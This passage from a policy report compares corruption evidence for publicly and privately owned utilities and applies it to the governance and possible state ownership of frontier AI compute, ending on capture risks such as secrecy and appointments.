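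An authority above the national government can act even when the owner, the regulator and the legislature all want to overlook a breach. In 2012, the European Court of Justice ruled that Britain had broken EU law by allowing untreated sewage to overflow too often in London, where Thames Water runs the sewers. The ruling was against the state, so ministers could not treat the pollution as a private company's problem. The court lost this jurisdiction when Britain left the EU, and the body that now checks whether the British government obeys environmental law cannot impose fines.

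## What comparisons of public and private operators find

Konisky and Teodoro could compare violations and fines because regulators record them. People who pay or take bribes try to hide them, so researchers who compare corruption under public and private ownership must rely on indirect signs. Some ask customers about petty bribery, in which junior staff sell small favours such as a quicker connection. Others count the workers a utility employs but does not need, as a sign of grand corruption, in which senior managers and politicians share large sums. Legal capture may show up in who receives subsidies. A reform can reduce one of these three problems without changing the others. The main comparisons use data from 1994 to 2013, so they cover the wave of utility privatisation but little since.

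### Overstaffed utilities in Latin America

Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi studied 80 electricity distributors in 13 Latin American countries between 1994 and 2001. In more corrupt countries, firms used more labour and other inputs to deliver the same service. Dal Bó and Rossi attribute this to managers putting less effort into running the firm when they are busy with corrupt deals. Publicly owned firms were also less efficient, but this result was less robust than the one for corruption.

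Wren-Lewis (2013), in *Do Infrastructure Reforms Reduce the Effect of Corruption?*, asked whether ownership and regulation change the damage that corruption does, using data on 153 distributors in 18 Latin American and Caribbean countries from 1995 to 2007. A distributor has to serve everyone in its area and its network changes slowly, so its managers have the most direct control over the number of staff. Wren-Lewis estimated how many workers each firm would need for its customers and sales, and tested whether firms employed more when corruption in their country rose, as measured by a yearly index based on experts' ratings.

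He compared each firm with itself over time, so permanent differences between firms, such as terrain, could not distort the result. During the period, 53 firms changed ownership, nearly all from public to private, and 66 came under an independent regulator, an agency outside the ministries that does not take direct orders from the government.

Wren-Lewis estimates that at a public firm without an independent regulator, a one-standard-deviation rise in corruption was associated with 19% more workers for the same output. This link was about 40% weaker under private ownership and about two-thirds weaker with an independent regulator.

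| Owner | No independent regulator | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 19% more workers | 6% more |
| Private | 11% more | 1% fewer |

The figures for private firms are less certain. Very few private firms in the data lacked an independent regulator, and the 1% figure relies on the assumption that the effects of ownership and regulation can be added together. The result for private ownership was also no longer statistically significant when Wren-Lewis measured corruption through surveys of businesses or audits of Brazilian municipalities, or when he allowed for privatisation doing more good in countries with large budget deficits. The last test used only 302 of his 1,359 observations, so it may have been too weak to detect an effect.

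The result for regulators held in all of these tests, and in about 30 others that controlled for characteristics such as national income, labour laws and pressure from foreign lenders to reform. It lost statistical significance when he let the effect of a regulator differ from country to country. The finding therefore depends largely on regulators having done more good in corrupt countries than in cleaner ones, and the two groups may have differed in ways he did not measure.

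Wren-Lewis ranked regulators using a survey of more than 50 questions, such as who funds the agency and whether it publishes its minutes. Firms under the better regulators employed about a fifth fewer workers than firms under the worst 30%, but good and bad regulators weakened the link with corruption equally. Perhaps a corrupt deal is harder to make when a second office has to go along with it, even if that office is not very competent. However, the scores come from a single survey, so they may not reflect how good an agency was in earlier years.

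### What staff numbers miss

In Wren-Lewis's own model, a utility can employ fewer unneeded workers without becoming less corrupt. Suppose a town's grid firm needs either 100 or 140 workers, each paid $50,000 a year. The firm, the regulator and the politician know which, but the public does not. If the firm needs only 100, it can bribe the politician to let it collect $7 million for wages instead of the $5 million it needs.

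If half of all grids need only 100 workers, and half of all politicians take bribes, the public overpays in a quarter of cases. The average overpayment is $500,000 a year, or 10% of the efficient wage bill. In general, as a share of that bill, it is

ν × γ × φ × (1 − α)

where ν is the share of grids with low costs, γ is the possible overstatement (here 40%), φ is the chance that the politician is corrupt, and α is the chance that an independent regulator blocks the deal. Without such a regulator, α is zero. If there is one and it blocks 60% of attempts, the average overpayment falls to 4%, or $200,000.

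In the model, ownership is not part of the formula and affects only who gets the overpayment. Some of it goes to profits, bribes and higher pay, and the rest pays for unneeded workers. Suppose a public grid spends 80% of any overpayment on unneeded workers, and a private grid, whose owners want profit, spends 30%.

| Arrangement | Average overpayment per year | Average number of unneeded workers it pays for |
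|---|---|---|
| Public, no independent regulator | $500,000 | 8 |
| Private, no independent regulator | $500,000 | 3 |
| Public, independent regulator | $200,000 | 3.2 |
| Private, independent regulator | $200,000 | 1.2 |

Privatisation alone would have saved the town nothing, though a researcher who could see only the staff numbers would conclude that it had done slightly more good than the regulator. Customers would go on paying the same inflated bill, with more of it going to the owners and the people they bribe. The economy might still gain if the workers who left found useful jobs elsewhere.

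The model overstates the benefit of regulators because it lets them block a corrupt deal but never make one of their own. Some of the benefit would disappear if the regulator could also sell the higher revenue when the politician was honest. With the figures above, all of it would be lost if the regulator did this in 60% of those cases. Only a very corrupt regulator would do so that often, but if the utility captured the regulator completely, the town would be worse off than before.

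Price data would help show whether customers gained, but Wren-Lewis had them for fewer firms. Prices tended to be higher where corruption was worse, and the difference was smaller under a regulator or a private owner, but most of these results were not statistically significant. He also found no sign that the additional workers made power cuts rarer or shorter, so they were probably surplus. But as corruption rose, the share of electricity lost in distribution increased more at private firms than at public ones. Some of that electricity may have been stolen, perhaps with the help of staff, but the data cannot show this.

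### Regulators and private investors in African electricity

Imam, Jamasb and Llorca (2018), in *Sector Reforms and Institutional Corruption*, studied 47 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2002 to 2013. More corrupt countries lost more electricity in transmission and distribution, used less electricity per person (a rough guide to access) and had lower national income per person. They conclude that independent regulators made corruption more harmful to efficiency but less harmful to access, and that private investment reduced the harm to income.

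Their estimates seem to support the opposite conclusions. Their corruption index runs from −2.5 to 2.5 and rises as corruption falls, whereas Wren-Lewis had reversed his index so that it rose with corruption. This changes how to read the interaction terms, which measure how much a reform strengthens or weakens the link with corruption. The table shows the immediate effect of a one-point improvement in the index in a country that has adopted no reform other than the one named.

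| Outcome | Reform | Effect without the reform | Effect with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of electricity lost | Independent regulator | 16.4 points lower | 6.7 points lower |
| Electricity use per person | Independent regulator | 10% higher | 28% higher |
| National income per person | Private investment | 14% higher | 34% higher |

The share of electricity lost depends less on how corrupt a country is when it has a regulator, as Wren-Lewis's results would suggest. Having a regulator is associated with losses about six percentage points lower in a very corrupt country (an index of −1.5), but almost nine points higher in a fairly clean one (an index of zero). In the other two rows, however, electricity use and income depend more on corruption once a country has adopted the reform, so corrupt countries benefit from it less.

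This evidence is weaker than Wren-Lewis's. Imam and colleagues had figures on losses for fewer than half of the country-years in their data. They counted a country as having private investment even if private firms only generated power, the most common arrangement, so the results are little help in deciding who should own the network. Many of the regulators may also have been independent in name only. In some countries where regulators tried to assert themselves, turnover among their board members and managers was high.

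*Utilities Reforms and Corruption in Developing Countries* (Estache, Goicoechea and Trujillo, 2012) covers energy, telecommunications and water, and finds that neither privatisation nor independent regulators had always improved access, affordability or quality as reformers expected.

### Bribes to utility staff

For petty bribery, the evidence favours private ownership. In 1999, a World Bank survey asked managers in Eastern Europe and Central Asia whether "firms like yours" had to make unofficial payments to get or keep an electricity or telephone connection, a wording that let them answer without admitting to anything. Clarke and Xu analysed the answers of about 2,000 firms in 21 countries in *Privatization, Competition and Corruption* (2002; journal version 2004).

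The probability that an average firm paid such bribes was 15.1 percentage points lower where private investors owned the main telephone company, and 12.4 points lower where electricity distribution was privately owned. These estimates control for the number of telephone lines, competition from mobile operators, and national differences in income, growth, trade and democracy. A third mobile operator also reduced the probability by about five points, presumably because customers could leave a company whose staff demanded bribes.

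Clarke and Xu suggest that private owners punish corrupt employees more severely because they bear the cost. If a technician takes $50 to ignore a $200 unpaid bill, the owner loses $200. In a state company, the loss falls on taxpayers, who have little reason to watch the technician. But this argument applies only when the bribe costs the owner money. If a manager bribes a regulator to approve a higher tariff, the owner gains, as FirstEnergy's shareholders did when its rate case was cancelled.

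Clarke and Xu found more signs of extortion than of "speed money", the petty bribes that some economists have defended because they let the customers who most need a service jump the queue. Firms behind on their utility bills were more likely to pay bribes, while being behind on wages made no clear difference. Utility staff can see an overdue bill and threaten to cut the firm off, but they usually know nothing about its payroll. New private firms were almost ten percentage points more likely to pay bribes than other firms. Firms with over 500 employees were about 15 points less likely to pay than those with fewer than ten, perhaps because they had the connections to refuse.

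Clarke and Xu's comparison of owners is less solid than a sample of 2,000 firms suggests. They knew whether a country had privatised any of its electricity distribution, but not how much, or whether a particular firm's supplier was private, so their main estimates rest on differences between just 19 countries. The survey question also combined electricity with telephones, so the effects of privatising each could be hard to separate.

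### Bribes that firms pay to officials

State companies may also have less need to bribe officials than private ones. *State ownership and corruption*, by Steve Billon and Robert Gillanders, uses World Bank surveys of firms in all industries from 2006 to 2010. Among 15,428 firms that gave a figure for their bribes, each percentage point of state ownership was associated with about $125 less in bribes a year. In a larger sample, firms with any state ownership were about eight percentage points less likely to call corruption a major obstacle.

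Billon and Gillanders explain the smaller bribes with a simplified version of Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which a politician takes as much of the private owners' profit as he can. If a firm earns $1 million and the state owns 40% of it, he can take at most the private owners' $600,000. The model also predicts that state ownership makes no difference to the obstacles politicians put in a firm's way, but the survey answers contradict this.

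The result for bribes is fragile. It was strong only in Europe and Central Asia, where each percentage point of state ownership was associated with about $50 less in bribes, and it disappeared when Billon and Gillanders measured bribes as a share of sales. Only 1.6% of the firms surveyed had any state ownership. A few very large bribes could also have influenced the estimate, since firms reported paying $2,746 on average, with a standard deviation more than nine times as large. Billon and Gillanders also found no link between state ownership and bribery on particular occasions, such as tax inspections, operating licences and government contracts.

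Even a solid result would not show that state companies are less corrupt, because the survey covered bribes that firms paid, not bribes that their managers received. If everyone involved in the Petrobras scheme had answered such a survey honestly, the contractors would have reported large bribes and Petrobras might have reported none. The scheme, one of the largest known cases of corruption at a state company, would then have counted as evidence for state ownership.

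### Cheap water for the well connected

Legal capture leaves no bribes to count, so researchers have to infer it from policy. Auriol and Blanc (2008), in *Capture and Corruption in Public Utilities*, began with a theory of what a well-meaning government short of money would do. It would leave the least profitable customers to small private suppliers. Its own utility would charge wealthy households high prices and use the profit to connect poorer ones or pay for other public needs.

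Auriol and Blanc found that private suppliers in sub-Saharan Africa served many poor and middle-income households, sometimes at monopoly prices, while public utilities generally served only the richest fifth of the population. Governments subsidised piped water heavily, and electricity less heavily, so public money went to the richest households. They concluded that the ruling elite had captured price-setting.

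Suppose a public utility in a poor city supplies 20,000 well-off households at a cost of $200 each per year and charges them $150. The treasury must cover the $1 million annual shortfall. If the cost of public funds, λ, is 1, raising that sum costs the economy another $1 million. The city's other 80,000 households help pay for a service they do not have. This can happen without bribery, since the officials who set the price may simply want low bills themselves.

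The argument depends on ruling out innocent explanations. Auriol and Blanc consider incompetence but reject it because the policy benefits the people who made it. They give less weight to the possibility that governments keep prices low for fear of angry voters. Imam and colleagues note that politicians know electricity prices can decide an election. Even a subsidy meant to please everyone will go mainly to the rich if only the rich have utility connections.

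Private ownership would not necessarily solve the problem, because the same elite would design the sale. Investors want the profitable customers. Auriol and Blanc calculate that selling the part of a utility that serves them, possibly in return for bribes, does the most damage in very poor countries, which can least afford to lose revenue that pays for schools and clinics. They argue that regulation matters more than ownership. They cite a study of power generation in 51 developing countries, in which neither privatisation nor an independent regulator made a significant difference alone, but countries with both had more capacity and more productive workers.

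### What perception indices measure

Wren-Lewis's study and the one by Imam and colleagues both relied on national indices of perceived corruption. These indices give an honest grid operator the same score as a corrupt customs office in the same country. Clarke and Xu add that people judge corruption by different standards. One person may compare the government with its predecessor, another with its neighbours and a third with an ideal.

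In Wren-Lewis's data, the corruption scores for Panama and Jamaica did not change over the years he studied, while Costa Rica's moved by 3.5 points on a scale of six. Real corruption seldom stays exactly the same for years, and a swing as large as Costa Rica's would be remarkable. Random errors like these usually make a link look weaker than it is. If half of the variation in an index were noise, a simple estimate of its effect would be about half the true size.

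Errors related to ownership are worse, because they can create an apparent link between ownership and corruption where none exists. A disputed privatisation gets heavy press coverage and may make a country seem more corrupt, even if its ministers stole just as much from the state company before. Martimort and Straub also expect customers to notice corruption more easily under private ownership. Studies that use perceived corruption as the outcome are the most exposed to this problem, and their results conflict. Billon and Gillanders describe two that used the same measure of privatisation. Arikan found that privatisation increased perceived corruption. Koyuncu and colleagues, who studied transition economies and allowed for the possibility that corruption influences privatisation, found that privatisation reduced it.

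Surveys of actual payments avoid some of these errors but introduce others. When firms in Billon and Gillanders's data reported bribes as a percentage of sales, most answers above zero were multiples of five, so many managers were probably guessing. Audits provide better evidence where they exist. Wren-Lewis measured corruption in Brazil by the share of audited municipalities where federal auditors had detected it, and his finding on regulators held up. But that test covered only 35 firms, and the auditors had examined municipal governments, not electricity companies.

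### Why the choice of owner distorts comparisons

States do not choose ownership at random, and the reasons for their choice may also affect corruption. Suppose there are 50 honest governments and 50 corrupt ones, each with one utility. Utility staff demand bribes from 10% of customers under an honest government and from 30% under a corrupt one, whoever owns the utility. If 40 of the honest governments privatise and only ten of the corrupt ones do, the average rate of bribery will be 14% at private utilities and 26% at public ones. Ownership does not cause this gap of 12 points, which is about as large as the one Clarke and Xu found for electricity. Their controls for income, democracy and trade would remove such a gap only to the extent that those factors reflect how honest the government is.

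The bias can also make private utilities look worse than they are, because rulers who expect bribes from buyers may be keener to sell. Governments have also often privatised during a financial crisis, and a utility's performance may then improve simply because the crisis ends.

Wren-Lewis compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the permanent differences between countries but not the changes that accompany a sale. He found that productivity began to rise before ownership changed. Auriol and Blanc cite a review of 116 privatisations of electricity distributors in Latin America, which found that firms cut more than 40% of their jobs and made most of their gains during the transition. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from changes made to prepare firms for sale, which a government could in principle make without selling them.

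Wren-Lewis also tried to isolate the part of each reform that had nothing to do with the electricity industry. He reasoned that a government that had privatised its ports or set up a telephone regulator was more likely to do the same for electricity, however well its distributors were performing, so he used reforms in those other industries to predict reforms in electricity. This worked reasonably well for regulators. For the combined effect of private ownership and corruption, the statistic that measures the strength of the prediction was only 1.6, and researchers usually want at least 10, so the test provides almost no evidence about ownership. Even for regulators, the method assumes that a government reforming its telephones was not also becoming more honest in ways that would have helped electricity anyway.

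The timing is some further evidence that regulators helped. The link between corruption and overstaffing weakened at about the time a regulator started work, with a slight change the year before, rather than gradually over the whole period. A slow improvement in government would not produce that pattern, but a package of reforms introduced together could. Such packages were common because international lenders often required several reforms at once as a condition of their loans.

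## Frontier AI compute: who controls it and how far it resembles a utility

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from wires, pipes and telephone lines. It applies to frontier compute only where compute resembles them, and the resemblance varies along the supply chain. A firm that wants to train a leading AI model needs chips, which one company designs and another usually makes. It also needs a data centre to house them and a great deal of electricity. It can build the data centre itself or rent computing time from a cloud provider.

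### Who owns each layer

The shares below are rounded industry estimates for 2025.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | The only commercial maker |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung and Intel | TSMC has about 70% of contract manufacturing, and more of the most advanced work |
| Chip design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google and Amazon | Nvidia has over 80% of AI chip sales on most estimates |
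| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 30%, 20% and 13% |
| Data centres | The cloud firms, Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and others | Several large owners |
| Power | Local network companies and many generators | One network in each area; generators often compete |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, is a rough way to compare concentration in these markets. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Contract manufacturing scores at least 4,900 because of TSMC's 70% share, and AI chips would score at least 6,400 if one firm has an 80% share. The three big cloud firms contribute 900, 400 and 169 points and their smaller rivals add little, so cloud services score only about 1,500.

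That score probably overstates competition in the cloud market, because it includes ordinary web hosting. Only a handful of firms and states have access to the clusters that train frontier models, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Shares can also shift within a year in a market growing this fast, but Mollman still called Nvidia the dominant supplier of AI chips in November 2026 (*Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*).

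ASML's machines and TSMC's most advanced plants are full bottlenecks because no rival has duplicated them at scale. The local power network is also a bottleneck, and most governments already own or regulate it. Nvidia is a borderline case. Most AI developers depend on its chips, but Google trains its own models on chips it designed itself. A few large firms compete in cloud services and data centres, and some of them operate in several layers of the supply chain. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) addresses concentration across layers as well as within them.

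The two tightest bottlenecks are therefore in the Netherlands and Taiwan. The US government can pressure ASML and TSMC through export controls and tariffs, but it cannot take them over or set their prices as a state commission sets a utility's. Most of what it could own or regulate directly is in the part of the supply chain where companies compete.

### The comparison with a power grid

| | Town power grid | Frontier compute |
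|---|---|---|
| Rival owners | None | Several for data centres, almost none for the most advanced manufacture |
| Duplication | Wasteful | Slow and very costly for chip plants, routine for data centres |
| Asset life | Often 40 years or more | Around five years for chips, decades for buildings |
| Costs | Change slowly | Fall quickly for a given amount of computing |
| Output | Kilowatt-hours, easy to meter | Chip-hours, which vary greatly in quality |
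| The state's role | Minor customer | Large customer, source of grants, military user |

A second grid would be pure waste in the example town, but a second large data centre is useful if the first is full. It also does not have to run cables down the same streets, because a customer in Ohio can use a data centre in Texas. Economies of scale are stronger in chip manufacturing, where a single advanced plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and in chip design, where one design can be used for millions of chips.

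Because chips have short lives, a regulated firm and its regulator would argue more about how fast the firm can depreciate them. Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on a cluster, including $6 billion on chips. If a cost-of-service regulator accepts that the chips last six years, the firm collects $1 billion a year for their depreciation. If the firm persuades the regulator that they last four years, it collects $1.5 billion a year. The extra $500 million is five times what the firm would gain in the first year if its allowed return rose by one percentage point.

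The firm recovers $6 billion either way. But on the shorter schedule it gets the money before anyone knows whether newer chips will make the old ones worthless, so customers bear more of that risk. Nobody can confidently predict how long today's chips will stay useful, so the estimate is as attractive a target for influence as the shareholders' return is in a rate case.

Rapidly falling costs would make it hard to set an accurate price cap for computing. Suppose a grid's prices start at cost, its costs fall by 3% a year, and the regulator, underestimating this by a third, requires prices to fall by 2%. After five years, ignoring inflation, prices are about 5% above cost. If computing costs fall by 30% a year and the regulator makes the same proportional error, requiring a 20% cut, prices after five years are nearly double the cost. More frequent reviews would limit the error but weaken the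 firm's incentive to cut costs.

Measuring output would be harder as well. A regulator can count chip-hours, but the newest chips, with fast links to thousands of others, may do several times as much work in an hour as old ones. A provider under a price cap could therefore save money by supplying older chips or slower links. Standard performance tests would help, but a provider that knew when they were due could prepare for them, as Southern Water's staff did for sampling days.

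The biggest difference between frontier compute and a utility is the state's role. A town hall buys electricity on much the same terms as any other customer, but armed forces and intelligence agencies may want priority access to compute, secrecy, and a say over who else can buy it. The American government already decides which advanced chips Nvidia may sell to China.

In November 2026 the US government also influenced who runs Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 11 November amid reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. On 17 November the chairman said directors did not intend to bring him back, but five days later they voted unanimously to reinstate him. President Trump said he had "convinced them", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call and Convinced Directors*. Nvidia said that advice from senior officials had satisfied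 its board that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, though the FBI was still investigating. Regulators of power companies do not usually have that kind of influence over who runs them, and the government did not need a shareholder's vote to exert it at Nvidia.

### Nationalisation and public stakes

By early December 2026, governments and their critics had proposed several ways to control AI companies or their computing power, and these proposals had reached very different stages.

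| Form of control | Status |
|---|---|
| US stake in Intel | In force since August 2025; a shareholder is challenging it in court |
| US stakes in quantum computing firms | Agreed in May 2026 in return for grants |
| US stakes of about 5% in leading AI companies | Under discussion |
| Federal fund holding half of the largest AI companies | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| Full nationalisation | Proposed by commentators |
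| Public computing programmes | Some running on a small scale, larger ones planned |
| Utility-style rules for AI or the cloud | Proposed by academics and campaigners |

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues for outright nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs cannot be trusted to control. He points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' warnings about extinction are sincere or a way to attract investors. This is a problem of hidden information, like a utility's hidden costs, but public ownership would solve it only if the state told the public what it found.

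Senator Bernie Sanders's more specific bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that would use the fund's votes to block decisions harmful to the public. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 per American.

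The leading AI developers still lose money, so the fund might have to sell shares to cover much of that payout. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its 50% stake in each company would shrink to about 30% in a decade, along with its voting power. The bill's goals of cash and control may therefore conflict. According to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*, the bill has "virtually no chance" of passing Congress, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund, an example Sanders often cites, is allowed to hold no more than 10% of any company.

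Some AI executives favour a much smaller stake. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI developers and in companies that use AI, and might distribute the returns to households. By then, White House officials had been discussing a donation of OpenAI shares with its chief executive, Sam Altman, for about a year, according to CNBC (cited in Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting that each leading company give 5% (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*). At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI has since sought, 5% of its shares would be worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 per American.

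Around the start of October, TIME asked Trump whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, and he answered "I might" (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*). TAG24 cites a report that the Treasury secretary wants to put any shares into savings accounts for children, while the commerce secretary prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

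Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a fund of its own on 18 October. It plans to commit 5% of its shares to a subsidiary for public benefit, and its board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline (The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026)). Shareholders have not yet approved the plan, and Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic has not yet explained how it will govern the fund. The plan is corporate philanthropy and should not count as public ownership, because it gives the state no shares or votes.

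Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, expects more partial public ownership of AI companies and proposes that it be passive. A separate public fund would hold the shares, with few or no votes, and the ministries that regulate or buy AI would have no part in running it. He worries that companies might otherwise give the government a few percent of their equity in exchange for lenient treatment. The terms of a deal matter at least as much as its size, and the Intel stake is the best guide so far to the terms the American government would accept.

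### The Intel stake

Intel both designs and manufactures chips, and it fell far behind Nvidia and TSMC in the AI boom. The Biden administration awarded it up to $7.9 billion under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip plants in the United States. The government would pay Intel as it finished buildings and reached production targets. Intel needed the money by the time Trump returned to office.

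On 7 August 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Trump praised him after they met on 11 August. A week later, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He added that the board could refuse, but he could not predict the consequences. Stan (2026), in *'Rejection will have consequences'*, takes these details from court documents that quote Intel's notes and minutes. The board approved the deal within days, although it called the proposed terms unattractive in its minutes.

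Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel got $5.7 billion at once and can earn up to $3.2 billion more for work on secure chips for the government. Intel issued about 275 million shares to the Commerce Department and set aside another 159 million, which it releases as the remaining payments arrive. The announced 9.9% stake counts both. The department must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions such as matters that could harm Intel's relationship with Washington. It also has a warrant to buy about 241 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its manufacturing business.

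In return for the shares, the government also dropped the construction and production targets attached to the $5.7 billion. Intel still has a reason to build the new plants, but the government can no longer withhold that money if the company doesn't build them.

The claim has been profitable. A hostile opinion column in the Los Angeles Times, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), put the value of all 433 million shares at $27.1 billion on 1 December 2026, down from a peak of $61.7 billion in June. But Intel had released only about 24 million of the reserved shares by late September, so the shares the government had received by then were worth about $18.7 billion at the 1 December price.

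Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the board and the Commerce Department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won the immediate release of the grants, and the department says the CHIPS Act allowed the deal. A federal court in Delaware is due to hear the case on 10 December. The warnings in Intel's notes may not prove extortion in law, but they show that the government had great influence over Intel before it owned any shares. That influence came from controlling money Intel was counting on, so a rule limiting the state's votes would not have restrained it.

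The government also bought a stake in Intel, the challenger, rather than in TSMC, the bottleneck. If Intel learns to make AI chips as well as TSMC does, customers will have a second supplier, which would be better for them than a publicly owned monopoly. Meanwhile, the government has a financial interest in one of the competitors. In May 2026, the Commerce Department made similar deals to support quantum computing, agreeing to give nine companies, including IBM, about $2 billion in grants in exchange for shares.

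### Public computing programmes

A state can also provide computing power without owning any part of a private firm. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024, giving researchers time on government supercomputers and on machines that companies contribute. In 2025, California passed a law requiring a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud cluster, though building it would need separate funding. The European Union announced plans that year for up to five "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Elon Musk's company xAI had already assembled a cluster of that size in Memphis in 2024.

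These programmes add competition in the layer that already has the most of it. They still have to buy their chips from Nvidia or one of its few rivals, and TSMC makes most of those chips, so a shortage at Nvidia or TSMC would hold back both public and private data centres.

Public compute clusters may be more useful as a source of information. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau et al., 2023) argues that building AI gives public bodies practical knowledge they cannot get by regulating private companies at a distance. A government that ran its own cluster would know what chips, power and staff cost, and could tell when a private provider was exaggerating its costs. Supporters of the Tennessee Valley Authority similarly hoped in the 1930s that its prices would serve as a yardstick for private power companies. A public cluster can serve as a yardstick only if it is well run and pays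 about as much for chips as private providers do.

Garrido-Merchán adds that the researchers and organisations using a shared cluster could set its rules and monitor one another, as farmers have long done with irrigation systems. Such arrangements work best when membership is clear and everyone who benefits contributes. A university consortium might meet those conditions, but it would struggle to raise the money for a frontier cluster.

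### Rules borrowed from utilities

Proposals to treat AI as a utility seldom involve setting its prices. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania, 2023) warns that monopoly in the layers AI depends on can hamper innovation and threaten national security. It draws on the American law of networks and utilities, which includes structural separation, a rule that bars a firm in one layer from owning a business in another. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* recommends structural separation for AI and also warns against public investment in chips that strengthens only the existing suppliers.

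Suppose a cloud firm could earn $20 million a year by renting chips to a start-up, but the start-up's product would cost the firm's own AI business $50 million. The firm would do better to refuse the start-up or delay its access. A rule against discrimination would forbid this, but an outsider would have to prove that the delay was deliberate. Structural separation would remove the motive, because a cloud firm without an AI business would have no such loss to weigh against the $20 million.

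Separation has a drawback here that it would not have on a power grid. Google's chips are among the few serious alternatives to Nvidia's, and Google could afford to develop them partly because its own AI teams and cloud customers would use them. Splitting up such firms might open the cloud to more AI developers but weaken competition in chips, where there is already less of it.

The Open Markets Institute's *Competition policy, rigorously applied to AI, will ensure AI benefits the public* goes further and would regulate cloud computing as a public utility, separate from the largest platforms. Bryson (2026), in *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, doubts that one country could do this alone and proposes a trade treaty among governments that respect the rule of law. A treaty would suit a supply chain that runs through Taiwan and the Netherlands better than a national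 commission would. But it would take years to negotiate, and the firms it named might no longer be the important ones by then.

### The case against government control

Adam Thierer opposes both outright nationalisation and small public stakes. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many firms try, and that a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

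The argument is stronger for AI than for electricity distribution, where engineers settled the basic technology long ago. A government choosing a national champion 20 years ago would probably have chosen Intel, then the most valuable American chipmaker, and might have protected it from the company that later overtook it. Electricity generation, which states long treated as a natural monopoly, is a similar cautionary example.

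The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*, an opinion piece, makes the practical objection that politicians would use public data centres to pursue other aims, such as employing only union members or buying only American equipment, and that the centres would then cost more and take longer to build. This is a prediction, but it is close to what Shleifer and Vishny's model implies about a politician who controls a firm's hiring.

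Thierer is less persuasive when he treats every public stake as a step towards central planning. A public fund without voting rights would not have to choose between technologies. The government already chooses between firms when it awards grants and export licences one company at a time, and keeping it out of ownership would not change that. His alternatives mainly suit the layers where firms compete. A broad tax could share the profits of AI without giving officials a say in any company's decisions, but it would not help a start-up that cannot get chips because TSMC has no capacity left to sell.

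## Capture channels if the state owns frontier compute

Public computing programmes are still small, so there is little direct evidence of how insiders would misuse a state-owned cluster that trained the most capable models. Some of the claims below are observed, meaning someone has documented the conduct in AI or in a similar earlier state programme. Others are inferred from utilities, where people had the same incentives. The rest are speculative, mostly because they depend on AI systems more capable than today's.

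### Secrecy

Armed forces and intelligence agencies would use a state-owned cluster, and foreign spies would try to steal its models, so the state would have good reasons to classify much of the work. Officials could then use classification to hide from legislators and courts the cluster's costs, its safety failures and what it is used for.

Such concealment also occurred in older secret programmes. During the Second World War, the US government spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, and most members of Congress who voted for the money did not know its purpose. Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into waste in war production, stopped asking about the project when the secretary of war asked him to. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the air force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in it. A victim's daughter found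 the report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

Presumably, officials would hide a cluster's overspending and failures too, and managers would keep some of them from ministers, as Post Office managers did over Horizon. They could not hide the cluster itself, which might use as much electricity as a city. Its purpose would be easier to hide, because the same chips can model proteins one week and search intercepted phone calls the next. Officials might also hide what a new model could do. This is speculative, but they would have a motive if they expected legislators to stop the work.

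### Appointments

A director and a small committee would probably decide who could use the cluster. People who wanted chips would probably try to fill the committee with allies, as Essa did with Eskom's tender committee.

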